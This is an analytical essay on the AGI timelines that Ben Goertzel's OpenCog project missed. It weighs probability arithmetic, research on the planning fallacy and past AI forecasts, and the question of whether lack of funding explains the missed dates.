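One critic, who claimed to know more about software than about AI, compared building a mind with existing programming tools to building an aeroplane with Neolithic ones. The critic argued that large programs were so fragile that even someone with the right general idea would fail. On this view, OpenCog could succeed only if some program for general intelligence was simple enough to write with current methods and the team knew what it was, which the critic thought "vanishingly unlikely".

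Another commenter objected that people understand both aeroplanes and stone tools, whereas nobody understood AGI well enough to say which tools it required. This weakens the case for confident pessimism, but it doesn't support the schedule, because nobody can estimate how long the work will take without knowing which tools it needs.

Joel Pitt, one of the developers, protested that AGI in "a few years" was not on OpenCog's roadmap. The critic found a milestone there for "Full-On Human Level AGI" in 2019–2021, and called AGI within a decade a very extraordinary claim that needed extraordinary evidence. Pitt replied that people had been promising human-level AI in ten years since the field began. This reply also somewhat weakens his defence, because none of those earlier promises had come true.

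A second OpenCog developer gave the most useful answer, which separated two questions. The first was whether the design would produce a general intelligence once fully built and tested. The developer cited publications containing intuitive arguments, mathematics and experimental results, but granted that these did not prove it would. The second was whether a team could build and test the design within a decade. The developer thought so, because the work required no major conceptual breakthrough, but considered it unrealistic to give an exact number of years. With adequate funding, the project seemed unlikely to take more than about 20 years.

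The two questions combine by multiplication:

chance of success by a date = chance that the design works × chance of finishing by that date if it does

Suppose a funder thinks the design has a 10% chance of working and, if it works, a 50% chance of being ready within ten years. The chance of success within the decade is then 5%. Allowing twenty years might raise the 50% to 90%, but the overall chance would still be only 9%. The developer's twenty-year limit concerns only how long a workable design would take, while the critic mainly doubted that the design would work.

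Elsewhere in the discussion, a reader wanted some sign that the OpenCog team had new insights, since plenty of other groups also said they were developing and researching. Another replied that evolution had produced intelligence without any insights, so enough hard work might succeed without much understanding, particularly with the tools of machine learning. That is a serious reply to anyone who thinks a theory must come first, but it doesn't help with the estimate, because nobody can predict how long a search without understanding will take.

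### Twelve parts and sixty-six pairs

Goertzel's reason for optimism in 2010 was that the whole should work if all the parts worked more or less as expected, and that they very probably would. "Very probably" can be true of each part and false of all of them together. Suppose a design has twelve essential parts, each with a 95% chance of working, and that a failure in one has no bearing on the others. The chance that all twelve work is

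0.95¹² ≈ 0.54

or 54%. At 90% each, it is 28%. For an 80% chance that all of them work, which is the chance of success Goertzel gave his project in 2009, each part would have to be about 98% certain.

The parts also have to work together. Twelve parts form

12 × 11 ÷ 2 = 66

pairs. Not every pair has to exchange anything, but CogPrime depends on many of them doing so. If all 66 matter and each has a 99% chance of working properly, the chance that all the pairs work is about 52%. Combined with parts at 95% each, that brings the total down to 28%.

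The twelve parts and the percentages are invented, so none of these results is an estimate of CogPrime's chances. Nobody has a record of similar minds that would supply real numbers. The arithmetic does show that being fairly confident about every part gives little reason to be confident about the whole design.

### How far the replies succeed

A builder can object that the failures are not independent. If the theory behind a design is right, its parts should tend to work together. Suppose the theory has a 90% chance of being right. If it is right, each part has a 99% chance of working, and if it is wrong, each has only a 59% chance. Each part's overall chance is still 95%, but the chance that all twelve work rises from 54% to about 80%. Multiplying the chances as if the parts were independent can therefore be much too pessimistic. However, this higher estimate depends almost entirely on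 the theory being right. In CogPrime's case, a mistake about cognitive synergy would damage many parts of the design at once.

Builders can also replace a part that fails. If each part has a 90% chance of working and a single replacement has the same chance, the chance of getting a working part is 99%, and the chance of getting all twelve rises from 28% to 89%. On average, 1.2 parts would need replacing. If each replacement took five person-years, that would add six person-years to a 165-person-year plan like Goertzel's, which an ordinary reserve would cover.

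This reply works well for isolated faults if the team can tell which part is causing the problem. That is difficult when the parts' abilities appear only in combination. A new part must also fit the remaining ones, and some repairs, like the replacement of Cyc's frames, affect the whole system. Being able to replace parts makes eventual success more likely, but it gives less support to a particular date.

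The builders' best reply is that a prototype is the only real test. If nobody can tell from a design whether it will work, funders who insist on proof before paying will never find out. Loosemore would have to agree with much of this, and Legg's comment about concrete designs suggests a similar view. The reply justifies paying for an attempt, but it also means that the $25 million would buy a test that may fail, rather than a toddler-level AI.

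A funder can estimate the cost of an untested design, given a probability that it will work. If a $25 million attempt has a 28% chance of success, a funder who backs many separate designs with the same cost and chance will spend about $89 million for each one that works. At 54%, the figure is about $46 million. Sceptics would do better to question the probability, for which there is hardly any evidence.

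A test also needs a result that would count as failure. The 1985 plan for Cyc had one, but Goertzel's 2010 plan did not. He expected funders to continue even if the toddler was late. That may have been a sensible guess about the funders, but it meant that no outcome would have shown the design to be wrong.

### Results that would count as evidence

*Is the AI Singularity Coming?* (2024), a sceptical blog post about Goertzel's more recent work, describes joining many narrow systems as a viable approach. It also says that nobody knows whether general intelligence would emerge or the systems would stay narrow and just work in parallel, which is the question an early test should settle. The post guesses that AGI is 20 to 30 years away, but that estimate has no more support from a tested design than Goertzel's own.

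A small experiment could begin to separate the two outcomes. A team could have outsiders write hundreds of questions like the one about Bob, the new playmate, and run the system once with PLN and MOSES exchanging help and once with the exchange switched off. Both versions would need the same total computing time, because translating problems between programs uses some of it. If the connected version clearly did better, the result would support cognitive synergy. If it did no better on questions of the kind the design was meant for, the project would lose its main reason for expecting these parts to produce a mind. Ten people might do this in a year, for $1.3 million at Goertzel's 2010 rate.

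Connecting two programs is still a long way from connecting twelve, so the team would next need to measure how much work each further part takes to connect. If the sixth takes less time than the third and the earlier abilities still work, the team has some basis for scheduling the rest. If each addition breaks more of what already worked, the last few parts could take longer than all the others together. The team would also have to let the system gather knowledge for itself and check whether its performance held up, since Loosemore expected problems to appear at that stage.

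Aviation had intermediate results of this kind. Others had flown gliders before the Wright brothers began, so it was reasonable to think that a glider with an engine would fly. Engines still had to become light enough, and somebody had to find a way to control the aircraft, but people could name these problems and work on them separately. A virtual dog that learns tricks is weaker evidence for an artificial toddler than a glider was for a powered aeroplane, because nobody knows what has to be added to the dog.

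## The objection from past forecasts

A sceptic can also doubt a five-year schedule without taking a position on cognitive synergy or emergence. People usually underestimate how long their own projects will take, and researchers have predicted since the 1950s that human-level AI was close. On this view, a funder learns more from the history of such plans than from the details of the latest design.

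### Thirty-seven theses

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used the term "planning fallacy" for the belief that one's own project will go to plan, despite knowing that most similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested it on 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses. On average, the students' best guess was that they would finish in 33.9 days. Those who finished took an average of 55.5 days, and four had still not finished two semesters later. Only 29.7% met their predicted date. Fewer than half met even the date they had given on the assumption that everything would go as badly as it possibly could.

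The guesses were still informative, because students who expected to take longer generally did (the correlation was 0.77). A funder comparing two honest plans could learn something about which team would finish first, even without believing either team's predicted date.

In further experiments, students who thought aloud while predicting talked mainly about their plans for the task and seldom about earlier ones. They blamed past lateness on outside, temporary and specific causes, so they saw no reason to expect it again. When Buehler and colleagues had students connect their past experience to the new prediction, the bias disappeared. Observers who predicted other people's times made the opposite mistake and guessed too late, so sceptics may do the same. *Is your time always running out?* (Jarrett, 2005) reports that groups of business students were even more optimistic than individuals,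 so working in a team doesn't seem to help.

### The outside view

The usual remedy is the outside view, predicting a project's duration from the record of similar projects rather than from its own plan. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman describes a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year, each member privately estimated how much longer the draft would take, and the estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

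Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar groups had done from the same stage. Fox, whose own guess had been as hopeful as the rest, realised that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. He also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later, after the education ministry had lost interest. Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke. He recommends starting a forecast from the record of similar cases, then adjusting it for what is known about the particular case.

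### Five years, compared with what?

Goertzel's 2010 plan allowed five years and 165 person-years for a toddler-level system. If it overran by the same proportion as the students' theses, it would take

5 years × (55.5 ÷ 33.9) ≈ 8 years

Kahneman's team took four times as long as it expected, and the same overrun would turn the five years into 20. Cyc took about three times as long and 13 times as much effort as expected. A project with the same overruns would need about 15 years and 2,200 person-years of work. At Goertzel's rate of $130,000 per person-year, the labour alone would cost $286 million.

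All of these comparisons assume that the project eventually finishes. A harsher sceptic would compare it with earlier attempts to build a general mind, none of which had succeeded by 2010. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases. If nothing else is known, and *n* attempts have all failed, then

chance that the next attempt succeeds = 1 ÷ (*n* + 2)

If we count ten earlier attempts, the chance of success is about 8%. Counting all of the roughly three hundred known cognitive architectures lowers it to about 0.3%, but most of their builders weren't trying to build a general mind. The estimate therefore depends largely on what counts as an attempt.

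Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, used the rule to forecast when AGI might arrive. He treated each year since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 as a failed attempt, which made 64 failures by the end of 2020. The rule then gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson thought this too high, because the same rule gives a 50% chance of success on the first attempt, and nobody in 1956 should have thought AGI that likely within a year. Starting from a first-year chance of 1 in 300 instead reduces the 20% to 4%. Counting each fixed percentage increase in total research effort as an attempt, instead of each year, raises the 4% to 8%. His overall estimate was also about 8%, with plausible choices giving 1% to 18%.

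In his framework, decades of failure are weak evidence against AGI in the near future. Anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% has to believe that, before research began, it already looked likely to take hundreds or thousands of years.

### Ninety-five predictions

Researchers at the Singularity Institute searched the literature for predictions about AI made since 1950 and found 257, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed those 95 in *How We're Predicting AI*. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint of any range. He did not adjust the date if the prediction was for an AI somewhat below or above human level.

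The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between experts were common. About a third of the predictions, 34 of the 95, fell 16 to 25 years after they were made. A popular explanation is that such a date is soon enough to make the predictor's work seem important, but too late for anyone to prove it wrong during the predictor's career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death. They rejected this idea because only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

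They also found that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts', and that the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed looked like all the others. They concluded that experts added nothing, and that recent predictions probably had the same faults as the failed ones.

Armstrong and Sotala's study excludes most of the builders' figures because it covers only calendar forecasts and leaves project plans like Goertzel's for later papers. Its 95 predictions can show that people in the field judge time badly, but they don't include any measured overruns.

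### The misread column

Four years later, the result about experts turned out to be a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the published data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, where one possible entry was "expert authority". An expert who gave reasons could therefore end up among the non-experts, as Goertzel did. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

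Armstrong then sorted the predictors by what they worked on. Of the predictions by AGI researchers, 54% were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers. Although the data were sparse, the groups' predictions no longer looked alike.

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* describes a separate problem with the comparison to failed predictions, which is that they are shorter on average than the full set even if forecasters' habits never change. Suppose that one person predicted AI in ten years, another in twenty and a third in thirty, and that each made the same prediction in 1980, 1990 and 2000. By the end of 2010, all three ten-year predictions had failed, but only two of the twenty-year ones and one of the thirty-year ones. So if failed predictions look like all predictions, as Armstrong and Sotala found, the newer ones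 probably follow a different pattern from the old. A direct comparison of predictions from before and after 2000 nevertheless found them much alike.

Until somebody builds human-level AI, only predictions of early dates can be proven wrong, so a list of failed predictions will make the whole field look too optimistic. Not all early researchers were optimists. AI Impacts cites a survey by the AI researcher Donald Michie, published in 1973, in which 63 computer scientists gave a median estimate of fifty years. The survey apparently offered no options between twenty and fifty years, so the median is rough, but it is much later than the dates people usually quote from that period.

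### AGI researchers and their colleagues

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, removed duplicates from the same data and added some missing predictions, leaving 65, according to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. For predictions made since 2000, AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives a median date of 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers, 2031 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else. These groups are small, with 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers and only six people in each of the other two.

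*Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* (Grace, 2015) considers three explanations for the 18-year gap. AGI researchers may underestimate how long their own projects will take. They may know something that their colleagues don't. Or people who already expected AGI soon may be more likely to work on it. Each explanation should produce a slightly different pattern in the dates, but Grace thought all three fitted the data roughly equally well, so the gap doesn't show that AGI researchers are wrong.

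### Who starts a project, and who gets the money

The third explanation is a selection effect, which very likely plays some part. Few people would spend twenty years on a design for a general mind if they thought the problem would take two hundred. AI Impacts estimates that this effect makes AGI researchers' predictions at most about two decades earlier than those of other AI researchers, because the whole gap between the two groups is about that size and some of it may have other causes. People who volunteer a prediction in public also tend to name dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answer surveys.

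Funders can add another selection effect. Suppose five teams would each need 15 years, but they estimate 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 years. Their average estimate is correct, but a funder who backs the shortest schedule gets a project that takes three times as long as promised, even though no team lied. A funder who never sees the 25-year proposal may not realise that there were longer schedules to choose from.

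Buehler and colleagues note that supporters of large public construction projects may deliberately underestimate cost and time to win approval. In 2007, Futurismic's *The AI Manhattan Project* said that Goertzel, who ran an AI company, probably had a vested interest in claiming that a huge effort could produce general AI within a decade. That interest is a reason to check his claim, but it doesn't show that he was insincere, and he also offered to bet on his later schedule.

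There is less evidence that funders reward early dates than evidence that optimists start the projects. LeCun, for example, raised $1.03 billion without publishing a date.

### What the builders can answer

Builders can reply that earlier projects had slow computers and poor theories, so their record is weak evidence of how a new one will go. This resembles the students' explanations for their late assignments, but such explanations are sometimes true, and computers did become enormously faster between the 1970s and 2010.

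But hardware can't explain every failure. Cyc ran for decades on steadily faster machines without beginning to learn by reading, and Voss believes that people could have built his kind of system twenty years earlier with enough money and effort. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", which is work that more labour and money will finish, from "insight", which needs an idea nobody has had yet. Managers can often estimate grind fairly well, at least on projects they aren't directly involved in. Anyone who argues from faster computers is treating AI as grind, and Armstrong and Sotala think that person must first show that no new insight is needed. Anyone who claims to have a better theory must show the same thing, so the argument again depends on the untested design.

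Yudkowsky was very critical of the builders' designs, but he also provides their best argument against the outside view. *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) complains of "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the comparison that suits it. One writer had compared the expected arrival of superhuman AI with prophecies of a new world, which have always failed. The economist Robin Hanson compared it with farming and industry, each of which made growth much faster. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a comparison, it would be the origin of life. He accepted the outside view for students' homework, where there are many closely similar cases. In an earlier message, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, he had reserved the term for cases where one can look up the last dozen times somebody tried "pretty much the same thing".

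Hanson answered in the comments that he had never meant to end the discussion, and that people can argue about which comparison is better supported. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, objects that many people now use “outside view” for surveys, hunches and a general dislike of strange conclusions. He still recommends comparison with a real set of similar cases.

There is no set of completed artificial toddlers to compare with Goertzel's project, so the outside view can't give a precise date for it. But the theses, the textbook and Cyc, which have little else in common, all point to more than five years. Yudkowsky's objection is much stronger against using such comparisons to dismiss AGI altogether than against using them to lengthen a schedule.

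The third reply is that forecasts of late dates have done badly too. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. A similar survey a year earlier had given 2060, so the date moved 13 years closer. The 2022 respondents had also expected AI to be able to write simple Python programs only in about 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest. The date also depends heavily on the wording of the question. The 2023 respondents gave 2116 when the question was about all occupations becoming fully automatable.

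Expert opinion is therefore a poor reason to reject an early date for AGI. But this reply supports forecasts of when AGI will arrive more than it supports the builders' estimates for their own projects, because someone else may build AGI first by another method.

### The estimates and their outcomes

Goertzel kept to his earlier date at least once. The New Atlantis (2009) reported that at the 2009 Singularity Summit he recalled the ten years he had given in 2006 and said he now had seven left. He added that the ten years had assumed "we really tried", and ended by asking for money and programmers.

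The table's due dates for Goertzel's estimates assume that work began at once with the effort or money he asked for. Where it didn't, a missed date shows only that the system doesn't exist, not that the plan failed with that support.

| Year | Whose estimate | Target | Resources | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Lenat and colleagues, Cyc | an encoded encyclopedia | 150 person-years of data entry, plus researchers | about 1995 | target changed; a million axioms by 1995, but no learning by reading |
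| About 2000 | Yudkowsky | an AI that redesigns itself | $100 million a year | 2005 | never built; he gave up the plan after late 2002 |
| 2006 | Goertzel | a positive Singularity | a serious effort | 2016 | not reached |
| 2007 | Goertzel | general AI | a "Manhattan Project"-style effort | before 2017 | not reached |
| 2008 | Goertzel | human-level AGI | "adequate" funding | 2011–2018 | not reached |
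| 2009 | Goertzel | success, with a probability of 80% | $3 million a year | 2019 | not reached |
| 2010 | Goertzel | toddler-level AGI | 33 people, $25 million | 2015 | not reached |
| 2025 | LeCun, then at Meta | human-level AI | Meta's research plan, with no obstacles | 2030–31 at the earliest | not yet due; he left Meta that year |
| About 2026 | Voss, Aigo | software that can learn any educated remote worker's job | about 62 people | 18–24 months after hiring 50 of them | still seeking the money in mid-2026 |

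## Whether lack of money explains the missed dates

Goertzel made most of the dates he missed conditional on funding, and for many years he had only a small part of what he asked for. Lack of money is a fair defence of the dates before 2018 but a weaker one for the later dates, because a company he led raised $36 million in about a minute in December 2017.

### The roadmap for 2011 to 2023

OpenCog's developers published a roadmap covering 2011 to 2023. They planned to build a toddler-level virtual agent and then complete an integrated prototype of the whole mind. They expected an artificial scientist by 2018, human-level AGI by 2021 and a system that could improve itself by 2023.

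Goertzel's team did not have the staff his plan required. His 2010 budget allowed 165 person-years for the toddler-level AI alone, while the funding he had nearly secured would pay a handful of people for two years. If a handful means five, that is ten person-years, and those five people would have needed 33 years to do the work in the budget.

Neither the toddler nor the complete prototype appeared. The project had virtual dogs and some early experiments with a small robot, but in 2012 its code still covered only part of the CogPrime design. Goertzel and Yu (2014), in *From here to AGI*, described the AGI architectures of the time as "partially implemented and inadequately tested". They proposed a new roadmap, in which one architecture would control videogame characters and mobile robots, work on genomics, hold conversations, prove theorems and learn programs. Developers would pursue all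 of these at once so that no single application could narrow the design. Goertzel and Yu thought the work might take a decade or less, which moved the latest date for human-level AGI from 2021 to about 2024.

By 2012, OpenCog's tools could suggest biological hypotheses from medical abstracts. A scientist also has to choose questions, design experiments and interpret the results, and no OpenCog system was doing all of that in 2018.

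By about 2020 several developers were considering rebuilding the software almost from scratch. *OpenCog Hyperon* says that OpenCog was hard to scale and hard to use. When two of the developers connected it to a neural-network library, the combination was inefficient because OpenCog ran much more slowly than modern neural-network software. The team was therefore replacing the program at about the time the roadmap gave for using it to produce human-level AGI. In October 2023 the replacement, Hyperon, was still in progress, and the developers were still hoping for self-improvement.

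The project missed the dates for all five stages, but these weren't five separate failures. Each stage needed the one before it, so once the toddler stage was late, the rest were almost bound to be late too.

### Goertzel's explanation

Goertzel said in 2020 that the funding the roadmap depended on had never come, and that a search for donors in 2016 had failed. He believed that budgets on the scale of those at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, would have brought the goal close.

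The staffing figures support the first part of this explanation. Five or ten people can't keep to a schedule written for 33, especially when paying customers decide much of what they work on. The comparison with better-funded rivals is also fair, within limits. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2020) surveyed AGI projects and found that the largest had over 100 times as many full-time staff as the smallest.

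The remark about DeepMind is harder to reconcile with the earlier estimate. DeepMind was spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year by then, and in 2010 Goertzel had asked for $5 million a year. The two figures need not conflict, since the smaller one was for a toddler-level mind and his FAQ priced an adult-level one at hundreds of millions. But a donor who had paid the $25 million and not received a toddler-level mind could have heard in 2020 that a serious attempt needed a hundred times as much per year.

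In a 2020 interview summarized in Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?*, Goertzel said the other main obstacle was that existing computing infrastructure was unsuitable. He thought the laboratories that did have money were spending it on "intellectual dead ends". Yet Goertzel (2010) had written that the computing resources already available were enough for his design.

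Webmind, Goertzel's company of the late 1990s, did have money for a few years. In the Hyperon paper he attributes its failure to produce a practical AGI system to the technology of the time. He may well be right, but then money was not the obstacle in the one period when he had plenty of it.

The rebuilding of OpenCog could be evidence for or against lack of money as the explanation. The 2010 budget included five programmers to make the software run efficiently on many machines. With those programmers, the team might have found the limits in 2012 and dealt with them. Or it might have had to start again halfway through a five-year plan that left no time to do so.

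The rebuilding included a new programming language, MeTTa. Goertzel had long thought that AGI researchers should resist inventing languages, because so many had found thirty years later that they had spent most of their careers on one. He decided that this case was different because his team had already built several prototypes in other languages and knew what it needed. With more money, the team would probably have built those prototypes sooner, but the 2010 estimate assumed that it already knew enough.

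### The money that arrived

SingularityNET, which Goertzel led as chief executive, runs an online marketplace where developers can sell AI services. In December 2017 it sold digital tokens for use in the marketplace. FinSMEs (2017) reprinted the company's announcement that it had raised $36 million in less than 60 seconds, and finews.asia put the time at 66 seconds. In *SingularityNET’s Ben Goertzel has a grand vision for the future of AI*, Goertzel wrote that he had "finally gotten some significant funding behind my AGI visions".

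The sum was larger than the 2010 budget. About 69% of it would have paid for the $25 million American version of the project, and 28% for the cheapest version, at $10 million. But the buyers were paying for a marketplace, which the company had to build. The announcement describes a coordinated AGI within the network as a long-term goal and gives no breakdown of the spending, so outsiders can't work out how much went to OpenCog.

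SingularityNET could probably have raised more. More than 20,000 people had registered, offering a total of $361 million, but the company had set a limit of $36 million. A co-founder, Simone Giacomelli, said it would have been irresponsible to take too much. Identity and money-laundering checks cut the number of buyers to 5,000, so not all of the $361 million was available. If the offers shrank in proportion, about $90 million remained, which is two and a half times what the company took and more than three times what Goertzel had wanted for a toddler-level AI.

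Decrypt's *SingularityNET Puts $53 Million Toward an AI ‘Supercomputer’ and New Data Centers* describes later spending meant to support AGI research. The 2010 plan had allowed about $3.5 million over five years for computers and an office, so this was about fifteen times as much. But it pays for machines, and the 2010 plan mostly lacked programmers. Some of the $53 million may also have come from the token sale, so it shouldn't be added to the $36 million.

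SingularityNET has since joined with the companies Fetch.ai and CUDOS in the Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) Alliance. The alliance did not say how much money had been raised when it announced Hyperon's latest release. It has its own token, but the token's market value is not the amount available for research.

Goertzel's organisations did have funding after 2017, though the OpenCog research inside them may still have lacked it. In the 2023 paper he remarked that Hyperon would be far better funded if he had invented Bitcoin, so he evidently still felt short of money. But he was now running the company that divided up the $36 million. If little of it reached the design, the cause was partly a decision about priorities, not just a lack of outside funding.

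### Dates after the roadmap

Goertzel also divided the work into stages called V2, Sputnik and Apollo, after milestones in spaceflight. Sputnik was the demonstration he had wanted since 2010, one convincing enough to change funders' minds. He expected the first convincing demonstration to come in 2020 and later changed the date to 2025.

By then Hyperon had reached early test versions. Blockchain.News' *SingularityNET (AGIX)'s 2024 Report Highlights Advances in AI and AGI* (2025) lists an alpha release in 2024, and in late 2025 the ASI Alliance unveiled "Alpha 1" at a conference in Lisbon. Goertzel said that work remained, but that the Atomspace and MeTTa were now extremely fast and scalable. In December 2025, according to MEXC's *SingularityNET Reveals Unified Framework for AGI With Hyperon and PRIMUS* (2025), he published a white paper combining Hyperon with a cognitive design called PRIMUS.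 The alpha release gives developers software they can use to try to build a mind. It is useful progress on the scaling problem, but it does not give potential investors a system they can talk to as they might to a toddler.

His dates for human-level AGI also moved.

| Year | Estimate | Condition | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | OpenCog's roadmap | funding not yet secured | 2021 |
| 2014 | a decade or less | none in the published summary | by about 2024 |
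| 2018 | his sixtieth birthday, as a joke | none | 8 December 2026 |
| 2020 | 5–7 years, for his own project | "reasonable funding" | 2025–2027 |
| 2024 | 3–8 years, "quite plausible" | none | 2027–2032 |
| 2026 | about 2029 | none | 2027–2032 |

The World Economic Forum's *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans* (2018) includes his promise to delay AGI until that birthday. Futurism reported the estimate from early 2024.

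Between 2011 and 2026, the expected date slipped by eight years, or about half a year for each year that passed. It would not have slipped at all if the work had stayed on schedule, and it would have slipped by a full year every year if AI had always remained the same number of years away, as the common joke has it.

The comparison is rough because the estimates are not all the same kind of claim. The 2011 date was for OpenCog, as was the estimate of five to seven years that Goertzel gave in 2020, alongside a forecast of five to twenty years for the world as a whole. The 2029 date is only a forecast of when AGI will arrive, whoever builds it. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER* (Shapira), Goertzel endorses Ray Kurzweil's earlier prediction, which is based on the growth of computing power regardless of who uses it. AGI in 2029 would therefore not by itself support the estimate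 for CogPrime.

In that interview Shapira reminds Goertzel that in about 2007 he predicted AGI in ten years. Goertzel answers that the talk was about what could happen "if we really, really try", and that humanity hadn't tried but now is trying, as trillion-dollar companies show. This is a reasonable answer for humanity as a whole but a weaker one for OpenCog, because the companies are mostly paying for methods he does not think will reach AGI by themselves.

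He also tells Shapira that he expects to build general AI before the big companies and the Chinese government do. If so, the right design can succeed on a far smaller budget than theirs, and lack of money seems a less complete explanation for the missed dates of the previous fifteen years. Better hardware and software have probably made the work cheaper since 2010, but that means the project needed better tools then, as well as a donor.

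### When a problem is ready for money

In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) ask how anyone could tell that a crash programme for AGI would succeed. They start from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. They judge that the American government could have spent 40% of national income on the military uses of nuclear physics in 1932 and still not had a bomb by 1935. Nobody would have known what to spend the money on, because physicists had not yet broken the problem into pieces such as enriching uranium and shaping explosives. Physicists had done so by 1942. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme each took about 0.4% of national income, which would be around $80 billion a year for the United States in 2020.

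They define a problem's "surface area" as the number of places where people can usefully work on it at the same time. A problem with a small surface area needs a few thinkers to make discoveries in sequence, and hiring a thousand more people doesn't help much. A field is on the "runway" when the surface area has grown enough for a huge project to solve the problem within several years. They thought AI had most likely not reached the runway in 2020, but said it might already have, or that one last discovery might produce AGI without any runway.

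Levin and Maas suggest six signs of readiness. One is a list of sub-problems that would add up to AGI if separate teams solved them. CogPrime has a list, but in Goertzel's own theory the parts produce intelligence only by helping one another, so separate teams could solve every sub-problem without producing AGI. Another sign is a known relation between resources and results. Goertzel estimated roughly three to ten years whether the budget was a few million dollars or hundreds of millions, which suggests he did not know how results depended on resources.

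Money also helps more when the work depends on things it buys reliably, such as computers. Doubling the number of researchers doesn't double the number of discoveries, and salaries made up about 86% of Goertzel's 2010 budget. A project can use money faster if it has several ways around each obstacle and finds out quickly whether an attempt has worked. CogPrime had some choice of methods, but results come slowly when an AI toddler has to learn by living in a virtual preschool.

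The sixth sign is the behaviour of people with inside knowledge. If well-informed funders don't invest, they probably don't believe the problem is ready. This sign is hard to apply to Goertzel because he blames the failure on the lack of investment. Funders may have held back because they rightly doubted the design, or because, as he thought, an idea that needs a 900-page book is hard to sell.

These signs suggest that CogPrime was not ready for a crash programme in 2010, but Goertzel was asking for 33 people, not a crash programme. Even a problem that is hard to divide among many people may have enough work for 33. The signs are much stronger evidence against the idea that a DeepMind-sized budget would have brought AGI close.

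Levin and Maas describe the Strategic Computing Initiative as a pursuit of what people now call AGI, begun when researchers had only a primitive idea of what that would take. The American defence research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year on it from 1983 to 1993. Cyc's sponsors also paid for its full planned decade. These cases show that lack of money can't be the general reason why early projects of this kind fell short, though they don't show that CogPrime would have failed even with money.

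### Adding people

Even on a problem with plenty of surface area, extra staff save less time than a simple division suggests. As a rough model,

time = work that has to happen in order + (work that people can share ÷ number of people)

Suppose that two of Goertzel's five years go on teaching the toddler, which can't be hurried, and that the rest of the work can be divided among more people. With a staff of 33, the other three years come to 99 person-years. Doubling the staff to 66 would shorten the whole project to 3.5 years, and 330 people would shorten it to 2.3. If everyone stays to the end at $130,000 a year, the labour costs $21 million with 33 people, $30 million with 66 and $99 million with 330. In this example, spending more shortens the project, but each year saved costs much more than the last, and the project takes at least two years however much is spent.

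The model also overestimates how much large teams can do. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, wrote in 1975 that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers don't know the system, so those who know it have to stop work to teach them. There are also more people to keep informed. Doubling a team from 33 to 66 people raises the number of pairs who might need to talk from 528 to 2,145. Brooks admitted that his law was an outrageous oversimplification, and managers can reduce the damage by dividing the work cleanly.

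Brooks's law doesn't count against the 2010 plan as Goertzel wrote it, because he wanted a full team from the start, about half of them already familiar with the software. The law applies better to programmers hired with money that arrives late. By December 2017 the roadmap was years behind, and OpenCog's developers would soon be thinking about replacing the code. Programmers hired then to speed up the old plan would have spent months learning software that was about to be abandoned.

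### What the AGI researchers thought

In 2009, Ben Goertzel, the risk researcher Seth Baum and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on general AI. They asked when AI would reach four milestones, such as passing the Turing test, first assuming ordinary funding and then assuming $100 billion a year.

According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the extra money changed the estimates by only a few years. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of a machine passing the Turing test by 2040. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) report the respondents' reasons in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* Many thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people. One said that new tools have to grow out of older ones, which takes time whatever the budget. Several thought massive funding would slow the field because scholars would turn to administration and making money.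 Several also mentioned Japan's Fifth Generation project, a well-funded effort that committed to a single approach and failed.

The sample is small and unusual. Six of the 21 respondents were PhD students, four were not doing AI research at all, and people who attend a conference on AGI are likely to be optimistic about it. A typing error also gave some respondents a figure of $1 billion instead of $100 billion. Still, this optimism makes their doubts about money more interesting, since they stood to receive it. Goertzel and colleagues make the same point and conclude that the doubts were very likely sincere.

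The survey is often less relevant to Goertzel's case than it looks, because a hundred billion dollars a year is 20,000 times what he asked for in 2010. Several respondents recommended modest sums for groups following different approaches, and most favoured designs that combined several techniques. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), the journal version, says in its summary that the experts doubted massive funding most when it went to only a few approaches. Giving OpenCog $5 million a year, alongside similar grants to its rivals, is close to what they wanted, but giving OpenCog alone a budget like DeepMind's is close to the concentrated funding they warned against.

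### The factor of ten

In 2008 Goertzel said he would carry on if his estimate of three to ten years was wrong by a factor of five, but would seriously consider doing something else if it was wrong by a factor of ten.

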